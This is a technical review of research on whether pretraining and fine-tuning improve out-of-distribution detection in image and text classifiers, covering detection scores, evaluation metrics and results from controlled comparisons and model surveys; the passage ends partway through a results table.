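# Pretraining, fine-tuning and out-of-distribution detection: the evidence and the information-bottleneck explanation

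## Out-of-distribution detection, pretraining and the question at issue

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input is not the kind of data a machine-learning model was built to handle. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort microscope images of colon tissue into tissue types, and it receives a chest X-ray because a file was mislabelled. Every label the classifier can output is wrong, so it should flag the image for a person to check. An ordinary classifier outputs a tissue type instead, often with high confidence.

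Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) use the misdirected X-ray as an illustration in *Domain Feature Collapse*, without citing an actual incident, and also test it experimentally. They measured the share of X-rays that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of genuine colon images. With DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained on a large and varied collection of pictures and not trained further, the share was 0.1%. With a ResNet-50 trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet and then on colon images, it was 3.3%, 12.4% or 41.0%, depending on which of three formulas was used to calculate the detection score from the network's activations. The comparison suggests that the further training weakens detection, but the two networks also differ in other ways, and the range of results for the ResNet-50 shows that the formula matters a great deal.

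Results like these raise two questions. Does pretraining, meaning training on a large, broad dataset before training on the target task, help a model detect inputs unlike those of the task? If it does, why might further training on the task undo part of the benefit? One proposed explanation draws on Naftali Tishby's information-bottleneck principle, which favours representations that keep the information relevant to the label and as little else about the input as possible.

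### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data resemble the data of the task the detector is used for. For a pretrained model, this means the data of the downstream task, not the pretraining data, as Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) make explicit in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* A photograph of a dog is OOD for the colon classifier even if the model's pretraining data included a million photographs of dogs.

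For classifiers, whether an input is OOD usually depends on its label. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count an image as OOD when its true class is not one of the classifier's classes, such as a picture of a car given to a classifier trained on animals. The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input; many papers use the opposite sign.

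Accuracy under shift differs from out-of-distribution detection in that it measures how often a model still labels known classes correctly when they look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates the two by the kind of change involved. Semantic shift introduces new categories, such as a bicycle in front of a system that has no bicycle class. Covariate shift changes how known categories look, as when a system built on daytime images has to work at night.

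The terminology obscures this difference. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "OOD robustness" to cover both accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of OOD inputs, while Zhang and colleagues note that the phrase often refers only to robustness under covariate shift. Improving one ability can worsen the other. For example, a representation that ignores blur helps a classifier label a blurred photograph of a dog correctly, but it does not help a detector when blur is the only sign that the photograph is out of distribution.

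The same data can serve either purpose. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on one collection of film reviews, IMDb or SST-2, and measured their accuracy on the other. Uppaal and colleagues used the same pair to test detection, treating the SST-2 reviews as outliers even though both collections have the same two labels. Both uses are valid, but a good result on one problem is not evidence about the other.

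Outliers can also be in-domain or out-of-domain. An in-domain outlier belongs to an unseen class from the same kind of data as the training set. Yang and colleagues create these by withholding a third of a dataset's classes from training. For example, a satellite-image classifier might train on images of residential and industrial land and then be tested on forests and rivers. An out-of-domain outlier comes from another kind of data, such as a handwritten digit given to that classifier. A detector can reject the digit because it is not a satellite image, but to reject a forest it needs features that distinguish land uses.

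Benchmarks more often use the terms near-OOD and far-OOD, according to how close the outliers are in meaning to the training classes. In a standard example from Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan's *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a model is trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes. The ten classes of its sister dataset CIFAR-10 are then near-OOD, and the street-view house numbers of SVHN are far-OOD. An earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), describes near-OOD sets as differing only in their classes and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious change of domain. Near-OOD in this sense is roughly in-domain, and far-OOD is roughly out-of-domain.

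The match is loose, though. *OpenOOD* itself classifies pictures of clothing as near-OOD for handwritten digits, because the backgrounds look alike. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, closeness in meaning becomes ambiguous, and Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets by how hard they were to detect. Yang and colleagues point out that when the training set is narrow, such as a set of X-rays, the usual near-OOD and far-OOD sets both lie outside its domain. A high far-OOD score on a broad benchmark is therefore little guide to how the same method would treat an unfamiliar tissue type.

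### Pretraining and what can follow it

A neural network turns an input $x$ into a vector of internal activations $h(x)$, its representation (also called "features" or an "embedding"). A classifier's final layer then turns that vector into one number for each class $c$, the logit $f_c(x)$. Pretraining sets the weights that compute $h$.

Fine-tuning continues to adjust those weights on the task of interest. Fort and colleagues took a Vision Transformer, an image network pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection, and trained all of its weights further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Linear probing keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a new final layer, which maps the representation linearly to the classes. Frozen use involves no further training. The detector stores the representations of some in-distribution examples and compares new inputs with them. Uppaal and colleagues call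 this "zero-shot" detection because no task data change the weights, though the detector still needs task data for comparison. A linear probe and a frozen model have the same representation, so detectors that use only the representation behave identically on both.

In two papers on out-of-distribution detection, "pre-trained" means only that the network's training was over before the detection score was applied. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports results on a "CIFAR-10 pre-trained" network, and CIFAR-10 is also the in-distribution data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in the same way. These results therefore have no bearing on whether broad pretraining helps. Liu and colleagues also use "fine-tuning" for further training on in-distribution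 images together with a large auxiliary set of outliers, which trains the network to separate the two, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses no outliers.

### Four ways to score an input

The oldest of the common scores uses the classifier's confidence. The softmax function converts the $K$ logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of them:

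$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}},\qquad S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x).$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline and acknowledged its weakness. Their digit classifier assigned an average confidence of 91% to random noise. But detection depends only on how the scores rank, and real digits usually got even higher confidence. The score ranked a random digit above a random noise image about 90% of the time.

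Softmax throws away the overall size of the logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps the size:

$$S_{\mathrm{energy}}(x)=E(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}$$

With the formula's temperature parameter set to 1, the two pairs of logits have energies of −2.1 and −12.1, and the input with the higher energy is the more suspicious one. Liu and colleagues also show that the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The energy score needs no retraining. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, applies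 it to an existing classifier by replacing the softmax formula with the energy formula.

The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues works on the representation instead. It takes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's training representations, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the examples spread around their class means, pooled over all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest mean:

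$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a step count for more in directions where the training data hardly vary. Lee and colleagues motivate the formula by assuming that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, all with the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real representations, found that it failed, and dropped it. They scale every representation to length one, $z=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example $z_{(k)}$:

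$$S_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. The score needs no class labels, and the threshold comes from in-distribution data alone.

In the terms used in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), MSP and energy are output-based scores, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are feature-based. A frozen network with no classifier for the task has no logits for the task's classes, so only feature-based scores apply. Failure to detect an outlier does not prove that the representation lacks the information needed to detect it. The logits may not reflect that information, and even a feature-based score can miss it.

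No score is best on every test. When Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis score ranked 93.9% of pairs correctly and MSP ranked 89.9% correctly. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found 55.4% for Mahalanobis and 76.0% for MSP. Comparing two networks with a single score therefore partly measures how well that score suits each network.

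### AUROC and FPR95

The percentages of correctly ranked pairs are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input, so guessing gives 0.5. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two outliers score 2.5 and 4, there are six pairs. The outlier at 4 scores higher than all three in-distribution inputs and the outlier at 2.5 scores higher than two, so five of the six pairs are ranked correctly and AUROC is 0.83.

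FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. With only three normal inputs, the threshold must accept all of them, so it sits just above 3. The outlier at 2.5 is also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%. An uninformative score would have an FPR95 of 95%.

The two measures can rank methods differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the outliers, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% but AUROC worsened from 91.9% to 91.0%. Neither measure depends on how rare outliers are. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises about fifty false alarms for every outlier in the data.

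Some papers reverse the definition of FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues report the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers, and Zhang and colleagues' wording implies the same. In the small example, this reversed figure is 33%, because a threshold low enough to catch both outliers also flags the normal input at 3. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC is the same whichever group counts as "positive", so it is safer to compare across papers.

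### Entropy and mutual information

The information-bottleneck explanation is about how much a representation reveals, and its unit is the bit. The entropy of a variable $A$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about $A$ that comes from learning $B$:

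$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B),$$

where $H(A\mid B)$ is the entropy of $A$ that remains, on average, once $B$ is known. Suppose that a clerk writes down the result of each toss of the fair coin. If the clerk never errs, the note carries 1 bit about the toss. If the clerk writes the wrong side one time in four, at random, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits and the note carries only 0.19.

If the faultless clerk records tosses of the two-headed coin, following the same rule as before, the mutual information between toss and note is zero because the outcome was never uncertain. Mutual information depends on a probability distribution as well as on the mechanism that links the two variables.

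The same holds for networks. Let $A$ be the kind of image (colon slide or chest X-ray) and $B$ the representation. Over a dataset of colon slides alone, $A$ never varies, so $I(A;B)$ is zero for every network, including the unchanged DINOv2 whose features separated the X-rays almost perfectly. Over an even mixture of slides and X-rays, $I(A;B)$ can be as high as 1 bit for the same network with the same weights.

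## Controlled comparisons of pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

The most direct way to measure the effect of pretraining is to train the same network twice on the same task, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones ("from scratch"), and compare the results. This comparison is hard to make fair because the pretrained network has already had a great deal of training.

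He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, argued that this head start accounts for most of the apparent benefit. They studied object detection, which means locating known objects in a picture and doesn't involve detecting outliers. They trained Mask R-CNN networks on COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs, and scored them by average precision (AP), which measures how well the predicted boxes match the real objects on a scale from 0 to 100. After 180,000 training steps, the network pretrained on ImageNet scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the gap had closed, with scores of 41.1 and 41.3. Even then, the network trained from scratch had processed fewer images in total, since pretraining typically takes about a hundred passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

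The network trained from scratch caught up with as few as 10,000 COCO images, scoring 25.9 AP against 26.0 with pretraining. With 1,000 images, the pretrained network scored 9.9 AP and the network trained from scratch scored 3.5, or only 5.4 after its training settings were tuned. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that ImageNet pretraining speeds up learning but does not necessarily improve the final accuracy, unless data for the task are very scarce.

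### The reply: better uncertainty at similar accuracy

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted the point about accuracy and examined other properties of the classifier, including OOD detection. They pretrained a Wide ResNet, an image network with comparatively broad layers, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet images shrunk to the size of the task's images. They then fine-tuned all its weights at a learning rate of 0.001, low enough that each step changed them only slightly. Fine-tuning lasted 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels. They trained the control network from scratch for 100 epochs.

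Both networks were tested on eight sets of outliers, with the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. Three of the sets are synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each value is one of two extremes, chosen at random) and computer-generated blobs. The other five contain photographs. The last two columns of the table show the average of the published AUROC values over the five photograph sets.

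| Training task | All eight sets, from scratch | All eight sets, pretrained | Photographs only, from scratch | Photographs only, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 75.9% |

Most of the headline 14-point gain on CIFAR-100 comes from noise. With pretraining, AUROC rose from 48.8% to 96.5% on Gaussian noise and from 52.3% to 98.8% on Rademacher noise. Confidence scores from the network trained from scratch did not separate random pixels from photographs, while those from the pretrained network almost always did. This improvement would help detect input from a broken camera, but it is little evidence that pretraining helps detect unfamiliar classes. When the outliers were CIFAR-10 images, the near-OOD case, AUROC barely changed, going from 75.5% to 75.3%.

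The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence for pretraining, although the overall gain is smaller. The control network already detected noise well, so the improvement had to come from other inputs. With pretraining, for example, the score rose from 88.3% to 93.7% on photographs of textures and from 87.1% to 90.7% on CIFAR-100 images.

On Tiny ImageNet the benefit is doubtful. Detection got worse on four of the eight outlier sets, including photographs from other ImageNet classes (72.7% to 71.7%), and the average would have fallen slightly if Gaussian noise were excluded. This was also the only task for which Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika always removed the task's own classes from the pretraining data. For the CIFAR tasks, the pretraining data normally included 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, many of them dog breeds. The difference in results between the tasks can't show whether the CIFAR-10 gain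 depends on having already learned those classes, because Tiny ImageNet also has larger images, more classes and a longer fine-tuning schedule than CIFAR-10.

A direct test would repeat the CIFAR-10 detection experiment after removing the 153 related classes from pretraining. The paper reports that kind of test for three other measures, but not for OOD detection on CIFAR.

### Calibration, wrong labels, rare classes and attacks

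The three measures with an exclusion test concern a classifier's ability to learn from bad data or to withstand an attacker. To test label corruption, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, plotted test error against that share, and summarised the results by the area under the curve. To test class imbalance, they cut CIFAR-10 so that the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest 250. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly after an attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, choosing the changes most likely to cause an error.

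The fourth measure is calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Measure, on CIFAR-10 | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained without the related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 6.4% | 2.9% | No test |
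| Area under the error curve with corrupted labels (lower is better) | 28.7% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Test error at the strongest class imbalance (lower is better) | 23.7% | 8.0% | About 2 points worse than full pretraining |
| Adversarial accuracy (higher is better) | 45.8% | 57.4% | About 1 point worse, in a smaller network |

Removing the related classes made little difference in these tests, which is fairly good evidence that pretraining does more than show the network the task in advance. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika also measured calibration after pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. The calibration error was 3.1%, almost as low as the 2.9% with ImageNet.

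The adversarial result depended on pretraining with images altered by an attacker. Both networks in that row learned the task from such images, but the pretrained one had also learned ImageNet from them. Ordinary pretraining did not provide substantial protection. In the label experiment, the short fine-tuning schedule probably contributed to the result. A network that trains for a long time on wrong labels eventually memorises them, and the pretrained network needed only 10 epochs, compared with 100 for the control.

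These gains don't necessarily carry over to OOD detection. On Tiny ImageNet, with the overlapping classes removed, pretraining halved the calibration error from 8.5% to 4.2% but hardly improved detection. A network's confidence can match its accuracy on familiar classes without being any lower on unfamiliar ones.

### Text classifiers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for text in 2020. They trained sentiment classifiers on the SST-2 film reviews, then tested them on text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The detection score was again the maximum softmax probability. The pretrained networks were BERT and related Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which had learned from large amounts of text before fine-tuning on the reviews. The study compared them with older models, including a bag-of-words classifier,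 which ignores word order, and convolutional and recurrent networks.

The best of the older models, a convolutional network, had an average AUROC of 72.5%. The compressed DistilBERT reached 83.1%, BERT Large 88.4%, and RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, 88.7%. Some of the older models did worse than guessing. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 17% on newsgroup posts, which means it was usually more confident about a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about a film review.

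Even the better detectors raised many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 95% of outliers, BERT Large flagged 30.5% of genuine reviews on average, and the best older model flagged 63.1%. These rates are the reversed form of FPR95. RoBERTa flagged 43.0%, more than BERT Large, although it kept more of its accuracy when the style or source of reviews changed. More pretraining data improved accuracy under shift but did not consistently improve detection.

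The experiment did not isolate the effect of pretraining, because Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues also changed the architecture, and most of the older models already used a form of pretraining. Those models represented words with word2vec or GloVe vectors learned from large text collections. BERT extended pretraining to the whole network, so its representation of a word depends on the surrounding sentence.

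The quantity of text cannot explain BERT's advantage, since GloVe learned from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT from about 3 billion. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues suggested that the advantage comes from the diversity of the data and from self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels by predicting parts of its input, but they tested neither explanation for detection. They also rejected higher accuracy as a sufficient explanation, since more accurate image classifiers are not reliably better detectors.

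All five outlier sets came from sources other than film reviews, so the results concern out-of-domain text. Pretrained Transformers do not have an advantage in every kind of robustness. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that pretrained Transformers gave less robust representations than older models when the data were noisy.

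### Vision Transformers on similar classes

In 2019, pretraining had made no difference on the near-OOD test that produced its best-known success two years later. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Their best single model reached an AUROC of 96% with the Mahalanobis score, compared with 85% for the previous best method. They estimated human performance by doing a version of the task themselves, and also got about 96%.

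The 11-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the 85% came from a hybrid model with a different architecture and a different way of scoring outliers. The scoring method alone matters a good deal, since the same Vision Transformer reached 92% with MSP instead of Mahalanobis. Input size also differed. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) describes enlarging the 32×32 CIFAR images to 384×384 for a larger model of the same kind, whereas the Wide ResNet in the 2019 experiments worked at 32×32.

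Fort and colleagues did run comparisons that separate some of these factors. They fine-tuned several networks that had all had pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

| Network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
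| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision Transformer with ResNet layers | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

With the same pretraining data, the smaller BiT network scored below the older method's 85%, so large-scale pretraining was not enough by itself. Accuracy does not explain the differences either, because the larger BiT classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain Vision Transformer but detected outliers less well.

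Fort and colleagues inferred that pretraining helps Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers more than it helps BiT. That would explain the table, but so would those architectures being better detectors whether or not they are pretrained. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it includes no networks trained from scratch. Training Transformers from scratch was also difficult in practice. *OODformer*, another 2021 paper on detection with Vision Transformers, treats pretraining on large datasets as a precondition for most Transformers and so uses only pretrained models.

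Fort and colleagues also compared pretraining with and without labels. They fine-tuned a Vision Transformer pretrained by DINO, a self-supervised method, to 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They stopped fine-tuning a label-pretrained Vision Transformer early, at 88.7%, so that the two models had similar accuracy. The AUROC was 88.8% for the self-supervised model and 93.1% for the supervised one, but comparing one pair of pretrained networks is not enough to establish that labels caused the difference of about four points. The classes of ImageNet-21k may also include the supposed outliers, an objection that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) raises against tests of this kind.

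These detectors had high AUROC on ordinary images but were vulnerable to small, deliberate changes. Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel to make them look in-distribution to the detector. AUROC fell from 98.0% to 41.3% for the Mahalanobis score and from 94.3% to 27.5% for MSP.

### Unknown bacteria

In their other main experiment, Fort and colleagues trained networks to assign DNA sequences of 250 base pairs to ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. Sixty classes discovered after 2016 served as outliers. Detecting such outliers is a practical problem, since 60–80% of the sequences in a real sample may come from bacteria that nobody has studied. The outliers are in-domain because they are also bacterial DNA.

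Fort and colleagues trained a BERT-style Transformer to fill in masked letters of the sequences, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known groups. Compared with an earlier convolutional network, it raised AUROC from 64.8% to 77.5% with the Mahalanobis score and from 65.8% to 73.5% with MSP. Classification accuracy also rose, from 85.9% to 89.8%.

As with the images, the architecture changed together with the training. The pretraining was also unusual in using only unlabelled sequences from the benchmark's own training and validation sets, rather than a broad collection of other data. The validation set contains sequences from sixty further unknown classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016. These classes are not in the final test, but they exposed the Transformer to bacteria beyond the ten it had to recognise. Fort and colleagues also used the validation outliers to choose which version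 of the trained model to test. The result shows that learning from unlabelled data of the right kind can accompany much better detection of new classes, but not that general pretraining would do the same for DNA.

### Comparisons that change less at once

The networks in these experiments are old and mostly small by current standards, and the records they set are now of historical interest. Two later studies come closer to varying only the pretraining.

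*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) examines models that estimate their uncertainty in a single pass through one network. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, pretraining the encoder (the part that computes the representation) on ImageNet raised the score for detecting images of house numbers from 80.0 to 89.3 out of 100. The score for STL10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, rose from 80.3 to 85.5. ImageNet pretraining gave the best results on four of the five outlier sets.

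The study also tried pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself, with and without added noise. The score never exceeded 81.8 on house numbers or 80.7 on STL10, which is close to the result without pretraining. Extra training on the same images evidently helped little, so the benefit of pretraining in this experiment came from the different and broader data.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark with outliers drawn from ImageNet's own validation images, includes seven pairs of models matched except for their pretraining. In each pair, one model had ImageNet-21k pretraining and the other had only the 1,000-class ImageNet. The model with broader pretraining detected outliers better in all seven pairs, with an FPR95 that was 4.7 percentage points lower on average. The pairs compare more pretraining with less, rather than pretraining with none, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.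 Detection was still poor overall. Among 30 classifiers, each used with the best of 21 scores for that classifier, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, so even the best combination accepted nearly two thirds of the outliers.

### What fine-tuning contributed

Across the experiments, networks that were pretrained and then fine-tuned usually detect outliers better than networks trained from scratch, by an amount that depends heavily on the architecture and the type of outlier. These comparisons do not show whether fine-tuning is harmless, because they leave out the pretrained network as it was before fine-tuning.

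Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika report an AUROC of 91.5% for detecting CIFAR-10's outliers with a network trained from scratch and 94.5% with a pretrained, fine-tuned one. This comparison does not show whether fine-tuning improved or worsened the pretrained network's detection. If the frozen ImageNet network could have reached 97% with a suitable feature-based score, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by 2.5 points. If it could have reached only 80%, fine-tuning was responsible for the whole advantage over training from scratch.

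There is evidence that fine-tuning can erode a pretrained network's advantage in accuracy under distribution shift. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compares a large ResNet pretrained on JFT, a very large image collection, with the same architecture initialised randomly. It tracks "effective robustness", the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on unshifted data would predict. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the pretrained network had effective robustness during fine-tuning but lost it as training converged, while the randomly initialised network never had any.

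Fort and colleagues' experiments suggest that further fine-tuning instead improves detection, at least on CIFAR. Their Vision Transformer had an AUROC of 93.1% when fine-tuning was stopped early and 95.5% when it was fully fine-tuned. In another test, they trained a small classifier on the network's representations to recognise outliers, using a few known examples. With one example from each CIFAR-10 class, AUROC was 88.7% using the original pretrained representations and 98.7% using those fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The gap narrowed to two points with 100 examples per class, which suggests that much of the information needed to identify the outliers was already present before fine-tuning, but the classifier needed more examples to use it.

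## Surveys of many pretrained models, and whether they had already seen the outliers

Each controlled comparison covers only a handful of networks, so its results may not hold for others. A survey runs the same detection tests on dozens or hundreds of checkpoints, which are trained networks that other researchers have released. If pretrained checkpoints detect outliers better across many architectures and detection scores, the pattern is probably general. Surveys provide much weaker evidence about the cause than controlled comparisons do, because released checkpoints differ in many ways at once. For example, a network with broader pretraining often also has a newer architecture and a longer training schedule.

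Survey results also depend on whether the test images are actually outliers. In *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the popular outlier sets for ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. In Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the inspected images showed something from one of those classes, and in Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, 57.0% did. If a network correctly recognises hay in a picture of a hayfield, the test counts its confidence as a failure to detect an outlier. Such images lower the scores of better networks most, since a weak network is less likely to recognise the hay.

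Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. They added 17 synthetic "unit tests", such as plain black images and noise, which any good detector ought to reject. Difficulty still varies widely between outlier sets. For EVA02-L, a large image network, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports the best FPR95 among 21 scores on each set: 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 16.9% on NINCO and about 64% on its own benchmark images.

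### The type of pretraining changes which score works

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 296 Vision Transformers on NINCO and the unit tests, with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data. 222 of them were pretrained on labelled images, either from ImageNet-1k alone or from the larger ImageNet-21k, before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. The other 74 all derived from one CLIP network, which was trained to match pictures from the web with their captions.

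With the max-logit score, which treats a low top logit as a sign of an outlier, detection on NINCO improved fairly steadily with accuracy, regardless of the pretraining data. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an FPR95 of roughly 45–60%. With the Mahalanobis score, the best of them got below 30%, the lowest rate in the study, while the CLIP models commonly exceeded 90%. Someone using only the Mahalanobis score would therefore conclude that CLIP pretraining ruins detection, whereas with max-logit alone they would conclude that the choice of pretraining data matters little beyond its effect on accuracy.

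Bitterwolf and colleagues had seen a similar split in a smaller pool of 26 models. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved detection with MSP by raising accuracy, and it also improved the representation in a way that accuracy did not reflect. A pretrained BiT network with a modest accuracy of 82% outperformed every model trained on ImageNet-1k alone when the score used its representation. Five models with other kinds of pretraining, four of them based on CLIP, were among the most accurate in the pool but detected outliers surprisingly poorly. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) likewise found that the performance of Mahalanobis-type scores can change substantially with the pretraining data.

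The learning rate used in fine-tuning mattered too. For most of the ImageNet-21k checkpoints, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 gave a Mahalanobis detector that rejected nearly all the synthetic images. At 0.03, the detector always accepted at least 30% of them, even when accuracy was just as high. This comes closer to showing a cause than most survey results, because the same checkpoints were fine-tuned at both rates. Müller and Hein suggest that smaller steps better preserve the structure the representation learned in pretraining.

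They also applied the Mahalanobis score to the ImageNet-21k models before any fine-tuning. Some had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO, lower than any CLIP or ImageNet-1k model had with any score. But fine-tuning improved every one of them, and before fine-tuning they accepted 40–90% of the synthetic images. Fine-tuning evidently does not always weaken detection. This result may not carry over to a classifier that learns a few types of tissue, because ImageNet-1k is an unusually broad task and ImageNet-21k already contains its classes.

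### Newer training recipes: better accuracy, worse detection

Some surveys of "pretrained" models include no models with broad pretraining. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied the ImageNet classifiers in torchvision, a widely used software library. These models were "pretrained" only in the sense that they were trained on the in-distribution data, ImageNet. The papers that introduced the energy and Mahalanobis scores use the word in the same way. The results show how much the training method can change detection when the data stay the same.

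Torchvision offers two versions of many networks, the second trained with a newer recipe. For ResNet-50, the newer recipe raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and lowered the average AUROC by about 12. To find out why, Xiong, Xu and Yao trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one ingredient of the recipe at a time. Longer training, randomly erasing parts of images and changing their brightness had little effect. The drop in AUROC came from label smoothing and mixup, which both alter the labels. Label smoothing moves a small part of the target from the correct class to all classes equally, and mixup blends two images and their labels.

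Label smoothing and mixup both shrink the largest logit, proportionally more for familiar images than for outliers. Suppose a familiar image's top logit falls from 20 to 10 while an outlier's falls from 12 to 10. The classifier can still label the familiar image correctly, but the max-logit score no longer separates the two images. A nearest-neighbour score on the representation changed by at most one AUROC point when the same techniques were used. Xiong and colleagues could also improve detection by retraining only the final layer without them. Much of the drop in detection performance therefore came from the final layer, and the representation still held information that could identify the outliers.

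*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind. It applied 21 detection scores to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods, using eight outlier sets that included NINCO, textures, handwritten digits and synthetic images. The networks were trained only on ImageNet, so that none would have been trained on the outliers as part of a larger dataset. The table gives example results from the paper's supplement, averaged over all the scores and outlier sets.

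| Training method for ResNet-50 | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images, strongest attack | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
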